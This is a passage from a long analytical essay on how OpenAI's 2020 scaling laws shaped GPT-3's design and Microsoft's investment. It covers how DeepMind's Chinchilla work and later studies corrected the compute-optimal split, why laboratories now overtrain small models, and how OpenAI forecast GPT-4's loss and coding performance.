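where Cmin is the compute in PF-days after the correction for batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum compute, so GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days correspond to a Cmin of about 1,820. The formula then gives about 310 billion parameters. Dividing the full budget by 6N leaves enough compute for about 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 had a little over half as many parameters and trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

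The smaller models were further from the recipe:

| Compute (PF-days) | Best split under the 2020 recipe | What OpenAI trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 1.6 billion parameters, 24 billion tokens | 125 million parameters, 300 billion tokens |
| 268 | 46 billion parameters, 83 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
| 3,640 | 310 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |

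*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an independent analysis of GPT-3's results, makes the same observation. It describes 300 billion tokens as "inefficiently much data" for these models, so it does not extrapolate from their sizes alone.

A more realistic assumption about batch size widens the gap. At the loss GPT-3 should have reached, the 2020 formula gives a critical batch size of about 15 million tokens, but OpenAI used 3.2 million. Smaller batches waste less compute, so the estimate of Cmin rises to about 3,000 PF-days. The recipe would then have given about 450 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens.

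The 2020 study's formula for models of the wrong size implies that GPT-3 needed about 15 percent more compute than a model of the ideal size would have needed to reach the same loss, or about 40 percent more at the realistic batch size. The curve is so flat that even 40 percent more compute lowers the loss by less than 2 percent.

OpenAI had plausible practical reasons to train a smaller model than the curve recommended, though the GPT-3 paper does not explain the choice. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and Brown and colleagues list the expense and inconvenience of running GPT-3 among its limitations. Training all eight models on the same number of tokens also made them easier to compare. The departure from the curve turned out to be in the right direction, since Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that even GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

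### How closely the loss followed the curve

Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of each model throughout its training, together with six very small models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. As Henighan and colleagues record it, the line fitted to these results is

L(C) = (C / 3.47 × 10^8)^(−0.048)

with C in PF-days, which is the same as 2.57 × C^(−0.048). Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10.5 percent. The exponent is close to the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended for predictions, and further from their uncorrected 0.057.

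Brown and colleagues reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. This was the first strong evidence for the second step of the investment argument, that the curve continues to the size of the planned run. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they wrote that one could perhaps detect a slight bend in the curve.

A small deviation in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. With an exponent of 0.048, a model whose loss is 1 percent above the line has done only as well as the line predicts for 19 percent less compute. At 3 percent above, the difference is 46 percent. A bend that is hard to see on the graph could therefore matter a great deal to whoever pays for the next run.

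The result is also weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance. Brown and colleagues refer to a "predicted curve", but they do not give a dated prediction of GPT-3's loss from before the run. Anyone can reconstruct one from the January study, as follows:

| Formula | Loss at 3,640 PF-days (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 2020 law, uncorrected | 1.61 |
| 2020 law, corrected for batch size | 1.78 to 1.83 |
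| Line fitted to the GPT-3 models | 1.73 |

The range in the second row reflects the two assumptions about batch size. The corrected law comes within about 6 percent of the GPT-3 line, which is encouraging for such a long extrapolation. But the losses are only loosely comparable. Although both projects split text into tokens in the same way, they measured the loss on different text. The GPT-3 models could also take in 2,048 tokens of context, twice as many as most models in the earlier study, and more context generally makes the next token easier to predict. The similar slopes are therefore better evidence than the similar losses.

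Training GPT-3 used more than a third of the roughly 10,000 PF-days of compute at which the 2020 laws contradict each other. Its extra training text may have helped lower its loss. Under the 2020 law for data, the lowest possible loss would be 1.73 nats with 170 billion tokens and 1.64 with 300 billion.

GPT-3 showed little sign of memorising its training text. The gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text grew only slightly with model size. Under the 2020 study's formula, a model as large as GPT-3 needs about a trillion tokens to keep memorisation negligible, and Brown and colleagues used less than a third of that. Their result is still consistent with the formula, because the formula describes models trained almost until they stop improving, and GPT-3's training stopped much earlier.

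Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of text that predates the modern internet. GPT-3 had a perplexity, the exponential of the loss per word, of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for the previous best model that had no training on the collection. These scores correspond to losses of 3.02 and 3.58 nats per word. The improvement makes it unlikely that the falling loss merely reflected peculiarities of OpenAI's data.

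The fitted line gives a loss of 1.97 nats at the compute used for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.73 nats at the compute used for the full GPT-3. Nearly 14 times the compute would raise the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from about 14 percent to about 18 percent. OpenAI had to decide on other grounds whether that improvement was worth the money.

### A run too expensive to repeat

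Before training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tried to remove any text that also appeared in the tests they planned to give the model. They searched for matching sequences of 13 words and deleted each match along with the text around it. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, so some of the overlapping text stayed in the training data. Brown and colleagues write that by the time they discovered this, the cost made it infeasible to retrain the model.

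OpenAI's researchers limited the damage from the bug by dropping several tests that appeared almost completely in the training text and rescoring the model on the questions in the remaining tests that showed no overlap. Most scores hardly changed, and the researchers marked two sets of results as doubtful. The bug had little effect on the scaling curve, because they had separately removed near-duplicate documents to protect the held-out text on which they measured the loss. But the episode shows that OpenAI treated the training run as a single attempt, so a bad forecast would have been just as hard to correct as the bug.

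Published figures for GPT-3's cost are vague. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) puts it at "tens of millions of dollars". It reports that OpenAI gave Amodei, who led the research and later co-founded Anthropic, 50 to 60 percent of its compute for the project. That share may be a better measure of the risk than the dollar figure, since most of OpenAI's other research had to use what was left.

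The final run alone may have cost less. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips. If we assume for illustration that each chip sustained 3 × 10^13 operations per second and rented for $1.50 an hour, the run would have taken about 2.9 million chip-hours and cost about $4.4 million. The higher estimate could also include smaller models, failed runs, preparatory experiments and staff. In either case, GPT-3 used only a modest part of the $1 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest.

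### Microsoft's decision in 2019

Much of the evidence about Microsoft's decision comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable mission, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in 2026, and the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to the Associated Press report *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026). By then the parties had put years of private emails and memos on record.

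Microsoft was reluctant at first to supply OpenAI with computing power. In 2017, Musk asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers so that OpenAI could train a system to play the video game Dota 2. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, reports that the Microsoft executive Jason Zander called the cost a "non-starter". OpenAI went to Google instead.

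Microsoft executives had doubts about the research as well as the price. In internal emails around January 2018, Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as an interchangeable supplier of chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no immediate breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) when he visited OpenAI a year earlier.

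By June 2019, Scott had changed his mind. He and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, wrote a confidential memo asking Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. As GeekWire describes the memo, it contained three main arguments:

- Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead, and Microsoft was struggling to reproduce its results.
- Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build a comparable programme quickly and safely on its own.
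- Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, needed a customer with extreme demands, so that Microsoft could learn what infrastructure to build.

The argument about Azure could hold even if the models fell short of the scaling curve's forecasts, because a demanding customer would still teach Microsoft how to build large AI computers. In July, Hood wrote to colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it computing than from its capped share of OpenAI's profits.

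Other evidence from the same month points to Google. Scott emailed Nadella and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft was behind in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood and said it explained why he wanted the deal. Gates disagreed and, according to Nadella's later deposition, wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself.

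Microsoft's board approved the investment in OpenAI, and the companies announced it in July 2019. Within six months, they had built their first AI supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3. The scaling study was published in January 2020, so the board cannot have relied on the published curves.

OpenAI's researchers must have begun the work some time before the paper came out, so they could have shown Microsoft unpublished curves, which might have influenced the company. None of the documents that GeekWire and O'Brien describe mentions this. However, Musk's lawyers chose their exhibits to support a case about a broken charitable promise. A technical presentation on scaling would have been of little use to them, so its absence is only weak evidence that none took place.

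In retrospect, Nadella and Scott gave the technology a larger role. Nadella said in his deposition that he and Scott had eventually driven the decision because they found OpenAI's work on its GPT language models more promising than other approaches. O'Brien reports that OpenAI had told Microsoft its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing power, which is the scaling argument stated without the curve. Scott testified that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" that such claims would come true.

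These accounts do not necessarily conflict with the memo. A board might want a plan for catching up with Google, while the executives who wrote the plan also needed a reason to choose OpenAI as the partner. But Nadella and Scott were speaking years later, after ChatGPT, and on behalf of a defendant. At the trial, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not afford to build a second supercomputer for its own researchers. GeekWire reports that he also said the return could have been zero. Microsoft had an interest in emphasising how much risk it had taken, but the emails from 2017 and 2018 support him, since they show that the company's own experts had serious doubts.

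### What OpenAI's researchers remember

Amodei has spoken most about why the team believed in a larger model. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), the investor Anjney Midha asked him what about the first scaling-law experiments had given him such confidence. Amodei named an earlier model instead: "For me, the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019." Given five English sentences with French translations, GPT-2 would try to translate a sixth. The translations were terrible, but they showed his group that a model could pick up a task from examples. He recalled thinking there was no reason for the patterns they had already seen to stop.

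In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without end. He was describing the period after GPT-2 and GPT-3, so his account does not establish what the group thought before deciding to build GPT-3.

Other recollections put the origin even earlier. Amodei told Big Technology that he had been strongly impressed by the smooth trends he saw in speech recognition at Baidu, where he started work in 2014. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had set out his faith in scale in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models. He also said the first GPT had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released that model in 2018, so at least one detail is wrong. Small errors like this make such recollections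 poor evidence for the order of events.

Amodei was also speaking after the bet had succeeded, as the head of a company that raises billions of dollars on the expectation that scaling will continue. People in that position may remember being more confident early on than they were. But his answer to Midha is more credible because Midha had offered him the chance to credit the scaling laws, and he instead named a model with no published scaling law behind it.

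Some of his colleagues wanted large computers for reasons unrelated to curves. O'Brien reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the jury that progress in AI needs a big computer because the brain is a big computer. Altman recalled the 2017 victory over a professional Dota 2 player as a turning point for the company. Firmer evidence comes from 2018, when Musk wrote to Altman and the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that competing with Google would take billions every year. So OpenAI's leaders were discussing spending on this scale more than a year before the study appeared.

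Even after GPT-3, the curves may have mattered more to researchers than to investors. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Amodei to found Anthropic, told Big Technology that the founders had worked on scaling laws and "could see the path to the models getting good". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, recalled having essentially no data about revenue, market or product. He said he invested because of the people, and Amodei in particular.

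The dates and documents suggest that OpenAI believed in scale before it had the curves, which then made that belief more precise. By the time of GPT-3, Kaplan and McCandlish could estimate how much the loss would fall and recommend how to divide the compute, but they could not predict what the model would be able to do. Amodei told Midha he was really surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, a skill it had learned from the small amount of code in its training text.

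## How an error in the fit misdirected spending

OpenAI's 2020 scaling study gave laboratories a forecast of how far the loss would fall with more compute, and a rule for dividing that compute between parameters and training tokens. The forecast held up well, but the rule was wrong. The same training runs could produce both because the loss depends only weakly on the split. A model several times too large for its training text can still come within 1 percent of the lowest loss possible with its compute, so it looks normal on a graph of loss against compute. But the loss falls so slowly as compute increases that closing that 1 percent gap can take over 50 percent more compute.

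### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models to find the best split. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The team analysed the runs in three ways.

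In one method, the researchers trained four models of each size for different lengths of time and plotted each model's loss against the compute it had used throughout training. At each amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss had the best split between model size and training tokens of those tried. The researchers recorded the best run's size and token count at many amounts of compute, then fitted power laws to the results.

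In another method, the researchers set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each budget. Within a budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, the final losses at each budget form a valley, with models that are too small on one side and models trained on too little text on the other. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law through the nine lowest points.

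They also fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs, in the same form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the size term A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and the data term B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. As in the 2020 derivation, the best split is where a slightly larger model would lower the size term by as much as it raised the data term. This happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

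All three methods gave nearly that result. The last column below gives the best model size for 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the compute DeepMind had used for an earlier model called Gopher. The figure for the 2020 recipe assumes training at the critical batch size.

| Method | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest training curve | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
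| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |
| 2020 recipe | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | about 485 billion |

With 100 times the compute, a laboratory should therefore train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text. The 2020 recipe advised a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant. The first two methods give a ratio of about 22 tokens per parameter, which researchers usually round to 20.

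### Chinchilla against Gopher

These estimates were extrapolations, since Gopher's compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. To test them, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a very different balance of parameters and training tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

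| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in academic subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (a varied collection of tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples given) | 28% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

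Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, on most of the tests they shared. This is strong evidence that DeepMind had made Gopher too large, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio, because the team had only two comparable runs at that scale and none in between. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in using a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of the same text sources. The team found that the optimizer alone improved both the loss and the test scores, so the split between model size and data does not account for all of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher.

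### Why the 2020 recipe was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the error on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run, a phase called warm-up, and lower it towards the end so that the last adjustments are finer. OpenAI's 2020 runs lowered it on a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than a shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This mismatch was a real flaw, but two later studies found that it explains little of the error in OpenAI's recipe.

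Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to the 2020 study's decision to leave the embedding table out of its parameter counts. In their approximation, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has 5.7 million in total, and one with 10 million outside it has 20 million. Leaving out the table therefore exaggerates the growth of small models, since the counted size rises tenfold between these two while the true size rises only 3.5 times.

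To find out how much this mattered, Pearce and Song rewrote the 2022 formula in terms of the parameters outside the embedding table, then simulated 20 models covering the range of sizes in the 2020 study. The original formula has the best model size growing roughly as the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), but the simulated results seemed to follow an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Only the counting had changed, so the training method cannot explain the difference.

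Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 method at close to its original scale and then corrected it one step at a time. They analysed more than 900 runs, with models of up to 901 million parameters. Their starting point was OpenAI's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. On a large collection of web text, the exponents were:

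| Method | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| 2020 method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of compute even in a small model. OpenAI's models probably used the embedding table for this layer as well, so leaving out the table also left out the layer's compute. The omission understated the compute by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest.

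The warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Many small models would ideally have stopped training before it ended, so completing it meant training them on more text than they needed. As a result, the need for text seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The fixed batch size caused a similar problem, because small models used up their compute after a few hundred large updates. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size lowered the exponent to 0.50. This final version kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so learning-rate decay is not needed to get the 2022 result.

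The size of each step might change if the corrections came in a different order. The two studies also used much smaller models than Hoffmann and colleagues did. But they agree on the counting error, and both found that learning-rate decay had little effect.

These faults affected small models more than large ones, so they changed the slope of the line for the best model size, and the error became large when laboratories extended the line. The faults distorted the loss curve much less, partly by luck. Long warm-ups and large batches made the losses of small models too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. Porian and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled, so the loss curve from the uncorrected method closely overlapped the one from the fully tuned method.

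### An error in the correction

One of DeepMind's three methods also contained mistakes. The fitted formula recommended 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, well below the 63 billion and 67 billion from the other methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, investigated the formula at Epoch AI. They did not have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, using each point's position for its size and compute and its colour for its loss. After setting aside five outliers, they fitted the formula again:

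| Constant | DeepMind, as printed | DeepMind, unrounded | Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two errors. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the software that searched for the best constants had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed this second error. One clue was that the published interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would have required about 600,000 runs.

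The original fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The corrected fit gives about 20, which is consistent with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that DeepMind's description of its models allows three interpretations of their parameter counts, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, but that the choice hardly affects the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the parabola fits used with fixed compute budgets. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a rough guide.

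### GPT-3's budget, recalculated

The formula gives an estimate of how much compute OpenAI could have saved on GPT-3. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the rule C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 120N². GPT-3's budget was 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and therefore

N ≈ √(3.14 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D ≈ 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

OpenAI actually trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses, with the size term before the data term:

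GPT-3 as built: 1.817 + 0.059 + 0.132 = 2.009 (the parts are rounded)

The 51-billion-parameter model: 1.817 + 0.091 + 0.084 = 1.992

The better split lowers the loss by only 0.016 nats, or 0.8 percent. To see what that is worth in compute, one can shrink the better-proportioned model, keeping 20 tokens per parameter, until its loss rises to GPT-3's. This happens at about 40 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens, which takes 1.91 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3 therefore used about 1.6 times the compute it needed. The other sets of constants give higher figures:

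| Constants | GPT-3's fitted loss | GPT-3's data term | Compute needed to match it | GPT-3's compute relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, as printed | 2.002 | 0.25 | 1.22 × 10^23 | 2.6 times |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.976 | 0.22 | 1.40 × 10^23 | 2.2 times |
| Corrected | 2.009 | 0.13 | 1.91 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

The spread comes almost entirely from the data term. Going from 175 billion parameters to 51 billion raises the size term by about 0.032 nats with either the printed or the corrected constants. The extra text lowers the data term by 0.073 nats with the printed constants but only 0.048 with the corrected ones. DeepMind's printed constants therefore exaggerate both the effect of GPT-3's shortage of training text and the resulting waste.

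The corrected figure of 1.6 is the best of the three, but still approximate. The constants describe DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so 2.009 is not an estimate of GPT-3's actual loss, which was about 1.73 nats on OpenAI's own curve. The calculation assumes only that model size and amount of text traded off in a similar way for OpenAI. The formula may also be too simple. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* that adding the two terms gave about three times the error of a version in which the larger term dominates. *Skaling* (2026) also reports lower errors for a formula of that kind in most of its comparisons.

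OpenAI would have wasted more compute if it had followed its own recipe exactly. Under the corrected constants, a model with 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens would have used about 2.8 times the necessary compute. Other developers went further toward large models trained on relatively little data. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but only 270 billion training tokens, and used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. Its fitted loss is 1.995 nats, slightly worse than that of the hypothetical 51-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-3's compute budget.

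The waste also grows with scale. Suppose a laboratory had started from GPT-3 and used 100 times the compute, enlarging the model and the training text according to the 2020 recipe. By the corrected formula, it would have used nearly five times the compute it needed to reach the same loss. The loss would still have fallen, and the laboratory might have taken that as confirmation that it was spending well.

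### What changed in the investment case

Losses still fell along a smooth curve that extended to larger runs, so the first two steps of the investment argument held. The third step, dividing the budget well, had failed. Correcting it made compute a better investment, since the same money could buy a lower loss, but it also removed much of the case for building ever larger models.

It also required much more text. OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3. The 51-billion-parameter model would have needed twice that, and even the 40-billion-parameter model would have needed 800 billion. OpenAI would have had to collect more text or repeat what it had, which would have offset some of the compute saving. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should focus more on building larger datasets, but expected these to help only if the text was high quality.

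Training would cost far more if developers had to pay for the work of writing that text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what this work would have cost for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. Even with conservative assumptions about wages, it would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. Developers have almost never paid writers for this work, so most investment plans have left it out. An investor who expects courts or publishers to change that should add it to the cost of scaling. The supply of text could also run short, and spending more on chips would not fix that.

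### Why laboratories now train past the optimum

The compute-optimal split ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Processing a token for a user takes about 2N operations, so GPT-3 costs more than four times as much to run as a 40-billion-parameter model with the same loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. For a chosen loss, a developer should minimise

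6ND + 2NS

where S is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. If S is large, it pays to train a smaller model for longer.

One of their examples compares models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters that reach the same loss and each serve 2 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the comparison looks like this:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
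|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 260 billion | 577 billion |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Serving compute | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total | 7.2 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |

The smaller model costs more to train but saves about 28 percent overall. Its savings cover the extra training cost after it has served roughly 330 billion tokens. Sardana and colleagues found a saving of 17 percent using DeepMind's original constants, under which the smaller model needs much more text to match the larger one. In either case, the developer has to estimate demand before training begins.

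Developers have gone much further than this example. Among 257 models with reported parameter and training-token counts, Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the ratio grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to 2025 among models that anyone can download.

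In an extreme case from January 2026, the developer Liquid AI extended the training of a small model meant to run on users' own devices from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, according to its *Introducing LFM2.5*. The model has 1.17 billion parameters, so it was trained on about 24,000 tokens per parameter, or 1,200 times the Chinchilla ratio. By the 6ND rule, the training took about 2 × 10^23 operations, nearly two thirds of GPT-3's compute. The same compute could have trained a 40-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. That model would probably have had a lower loss, but it would have taken about 34 times as much compute to run, and few phones could have held it.

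The same logic applies to larger models with a mixture-of-experts design. These use only some of their parameters for each token, so they cost less to run than models of the same size that use all of them. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any token, trained on 17 trillion tokens. That is about 1,300 tokens per active parameter but 43 per parameter overall, so the ratio again depends on which parameters one counts.

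*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that cheap models are even more attractive when a product generates several answers to each question and picks one. But overtraining uses up text even faster than Chinchilla's recipe did, and *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) identifies the supply of useful data as the limit on this strategy.

A laboratory that trains this way can still use a scaling curve, but it has to measure the curve at the ratio of tokens to parameters it plans to use. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which they tested only on a model with 150 million parameters. When they grouped the runs by ratio, from 20 up to 500, the lines of loss against compute were nearly parallel, so a developer can choose a ratio and extrapolate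 along its line. Extrapolating from low ratios to high ones worked less well, because formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the extra text would help.

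## How GPT-4's loss was forecast from much smaller runs

OpenAI extended its curve to plan GPT-3 but left no dated forecast that anyone could check afterwards. It did make one for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it predicted the model's final loss and later reported that the prediction was accurate. This is strong evidence for the second step of the investment argument, that the curve continues to the size of the planned run. But OpenAI made the forecast after training had begun and presented it as a check on its training system, not as the basis for approving the run.

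### The loss forecast

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 covers the forecast in one short passage. The researchers trained smaller models with the same method as GPT-4 and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the power law with a floor that OpenAI had used for images in 2020, except that b is now negative. OpenAI then used the formula to calculate the loss at GPT-4's compute. Even a hundred runs of the largest size used in the fit would have taken only 1 percent of that compute.

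OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data, because a model can get a low loss on text it has memorised and public web pages are hard to exclude completely from a training set. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a later OpenAI discussion, quotes a staff member as saying of the codebase that "it's still the best thing" for this purpose. OpenAI's chart shows a final loss of roughly 1.2 bits per word, or about 0.83 nats. This is not comparable with GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token on ordinary text.

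OpenAI says it made the prediction "shortly after the run started, without use of any partial results". This made the test harder, since GPT-4's early losses would have made its final loss much easier to predict. But by then OpenAI had already committed most of the resources it needed. According to its launch announcement, it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure. It had also trained GPT-3.5 a year earlier as a first "test run" of the system, and had found and fixed some bugs.

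OpenAI's researchers probably looked at similar forecasts before they started the run, but OpenAI has not published any. The stated purpose of the published forecast was "to verify the scalability of our optimization infrastructure". If the training system works equally well at every size, a large run's loss should fall on the curve fitted to the small runs. A loss well above the curve would suggest a bug or a badly chosen setting.

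OpenAI also said in the launch announcement that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict in advance, which suggests that it could not do this for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The forecast therefore did more to justify investment in later models than in GPT-4 itself, since OpenAI could now tell investors that its method had worked once at full scale.

### The coding forecast

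OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write computer programs. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI fitted the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. This time the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

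Averaging logarithms gives extra weight to hard problems. If a model passes one problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, its ordinary average is 50 percent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30 percent. Suppose a small model scores 30 percent on this measure and k is 0.1. The left side of the formula is then 1.2, using natural logarithms. With a thousand times the compute, it falls to 0.6, which corresponds to a score of 55 percent.

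The formula is undefined when a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. Low pass rates also take many attempts to measure. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, researchers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before training began.

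OpenAI published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI did not explain this shortfall or give its size. One possible cause is that the formula sets no minimum failure rate, so it predicts almost no failures on easy problems. Ambiguous questions or faulty tests would cause some failures however good the model was, and these would be most noticeable in the easiest group.

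The 15 missing problems are a more serious gap for an investor. Developers build larger models in large part to do things that smaller ones cannot do at all, and this method cannot forecast those abilities. OpenAI also did not publish a forecast of the overall HumanEval score, which was 67 percent for GPT-4 and 48 percent for GPT-3.5.

Other researchers later had less success forecasting across such large gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to predict the pass rates of Pythia-12B, an openly available model, from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when those models had used at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute. When all of them had used less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The study used different models and a different benchmark, so it does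 not contradict OpenAI's result, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasts over a factor of 1,000 in compute usually work.

### What OpenAI did not publish

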